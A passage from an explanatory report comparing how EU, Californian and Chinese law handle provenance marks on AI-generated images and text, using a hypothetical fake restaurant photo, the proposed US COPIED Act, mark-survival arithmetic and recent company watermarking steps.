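| Who must preserve marks? | Signatories, when their tools process a marked file; platforms have no duty under Article 50 | Large platforms, from 2027 | Platforms must check for labels and add their own record |
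| Does the law ban removal? | No, but signatories must ban it in their terms or, for open-source tools, advise against it | Only for large platforms | Yes, if malicious |
| Does the mark lead to a person? | No | Only if the provider has kept a log that matches the identifier | Often, through verified accounts |

### The proposed COPIED Act

The United States has no general federal duty to mark AI content. The closest proposal is the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act (COPIED Act), which senators from both parties introduced in 2024 and again in April 2025. It would require makers of AI tools to let users attach provenance information, but would not require users to attach it. The bill would also prohibit people from knowingly removing or altering that information to further an unfair or deceptive practice, and large platforms from stripping it.

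This would avoid the main weakness of section 1202 of the DMCA, which requires a link to copyright infringement. A man who stripped the manifest from the rat picture and posted it as a news photograph to damage a business could violate the new rule even though nobody owned the picture. But the bill as introduced gives a private claim to owners of works of authorship that carry provenance information. The restaurateur has no rights in the picture, so she would have to persuade the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general to act.

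The 2025 bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and Congress does not appear to have voted on it. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### How each law handles three images

Suppose there are three versions of the rat picture. The rival made the first with a large provider's app and the second with an open-weight model on his own computer. The third is a copy of the first that a stranger saved and reposted.

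| Item | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a large provider | Signed metadata and a watermark if the provider signed the Code; free detector | Hidden disclosure with an identifier; free detector | Visible label and numbered metadata; account tied to a real identity |
| Image from an open-weight model at home | Possibly no mark; the rival must label it if he acts for his business | Possibly no mark; download sites face limits from 2027 | Possibly no mark; whoever posts it must declare it |
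| Copy reposted by a stranger | Neither the stranger nor the platform must keep the mark | Large platforms may not knowingly strip it from 2027 | The stranger must declare it; the platform adds its own number |

All three laws work best for the large provider's image, which was already the easiest to trace. In the EU and California, the restaurateur should be able to identify the tool herself. In China, the authorities should also be able to identify the account holder, although someone else may have used the account.

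All three fail for the open-weight image unless the rival cooperates. He can switch off the marking step, and he is unlikely to label the picture or declare it. California's limits on download sites could make unmarked generators less convenient to find, which might matter to someone who wants a fake quickly. The limits will not affect copies people have already downloaded or sites beyond the state's reach.

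The laws differ most in how they treat reposted copies. The Code requires signatories to ban the removal of metadata in their terms of use, but those terms do not bind a stranger who reposts the content. Chinese law applies directly to that person. The platform's own number could also help an investigator trace the content back through its reposts, but a screenshot would lose the number because it is stored in the metadata. The Chinese measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

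The EU requires providers to mark AI outputs but does not require platforms to preserve the marks, so many harmful fakes may reach victims without a readable mark. If 70% of harmful fakes came from tools that add marks and 62% of marks survived reposting, about 43% of the fakes would reach a victim with a readable mark (0.7 × 0.62). Persuading more providers to comply, so that 90% of fakes came from such tools, would raise the share to 56%. Getting platforms to preserve 90% of marks instead would raise it to 63%. The 70% is invented, and the 62% is the rate at which TrustMark still identified altered pictures in Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests. Survival rates vary widely by method, but the example shows why platforms matter as much as providers.

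### What companies have done so far

The strongest evidence that these laws change behaviour is that OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT text by default only in the EU. The AI Act, rather than ownership, explains this difference, because American and European courts treat wholly generated text in much the same way. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* in August that, as the new duties took effect, Anthropic had also explained how it would mark Claude's text. Anthropic's mark applies worldwide, so the European rule also affects text written outside the EU.

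The evidence of the law's effect is weaker for images because Google, OpenAI and Adobe were already marking them before August 2026. Meta seems to have added C2PA metadata only between March and August. Reinisch (2026) writes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the company has also launched a research demo that helps people find out whether Meta AI made an image. The law may have sped up these steps, but Meta had announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024.

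No European authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. It is too early to draw much from this, since providers of older tools had to comply only from 2 December and an investigation takes months. It is also too early to judge California's rules for platforms and download sites, which have not yet taken effect. China's rules have been in force longer, and its internet regulator has targeted unlabelled AI content in its enforcement campaigns. But the number of posts a regulator removes does not show what share of AI content carries a label, or how often a label led to the person who made a fake.

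Indicator tested platform labels and IPTC surveyed news images before Article 50 applied. Repeating both in 2027 would show whether more marks reach the public. To learn whether the marks help victims, someone would have to follow a sample of complaints about AI fakes and record how many led to the identification of the person responsible.
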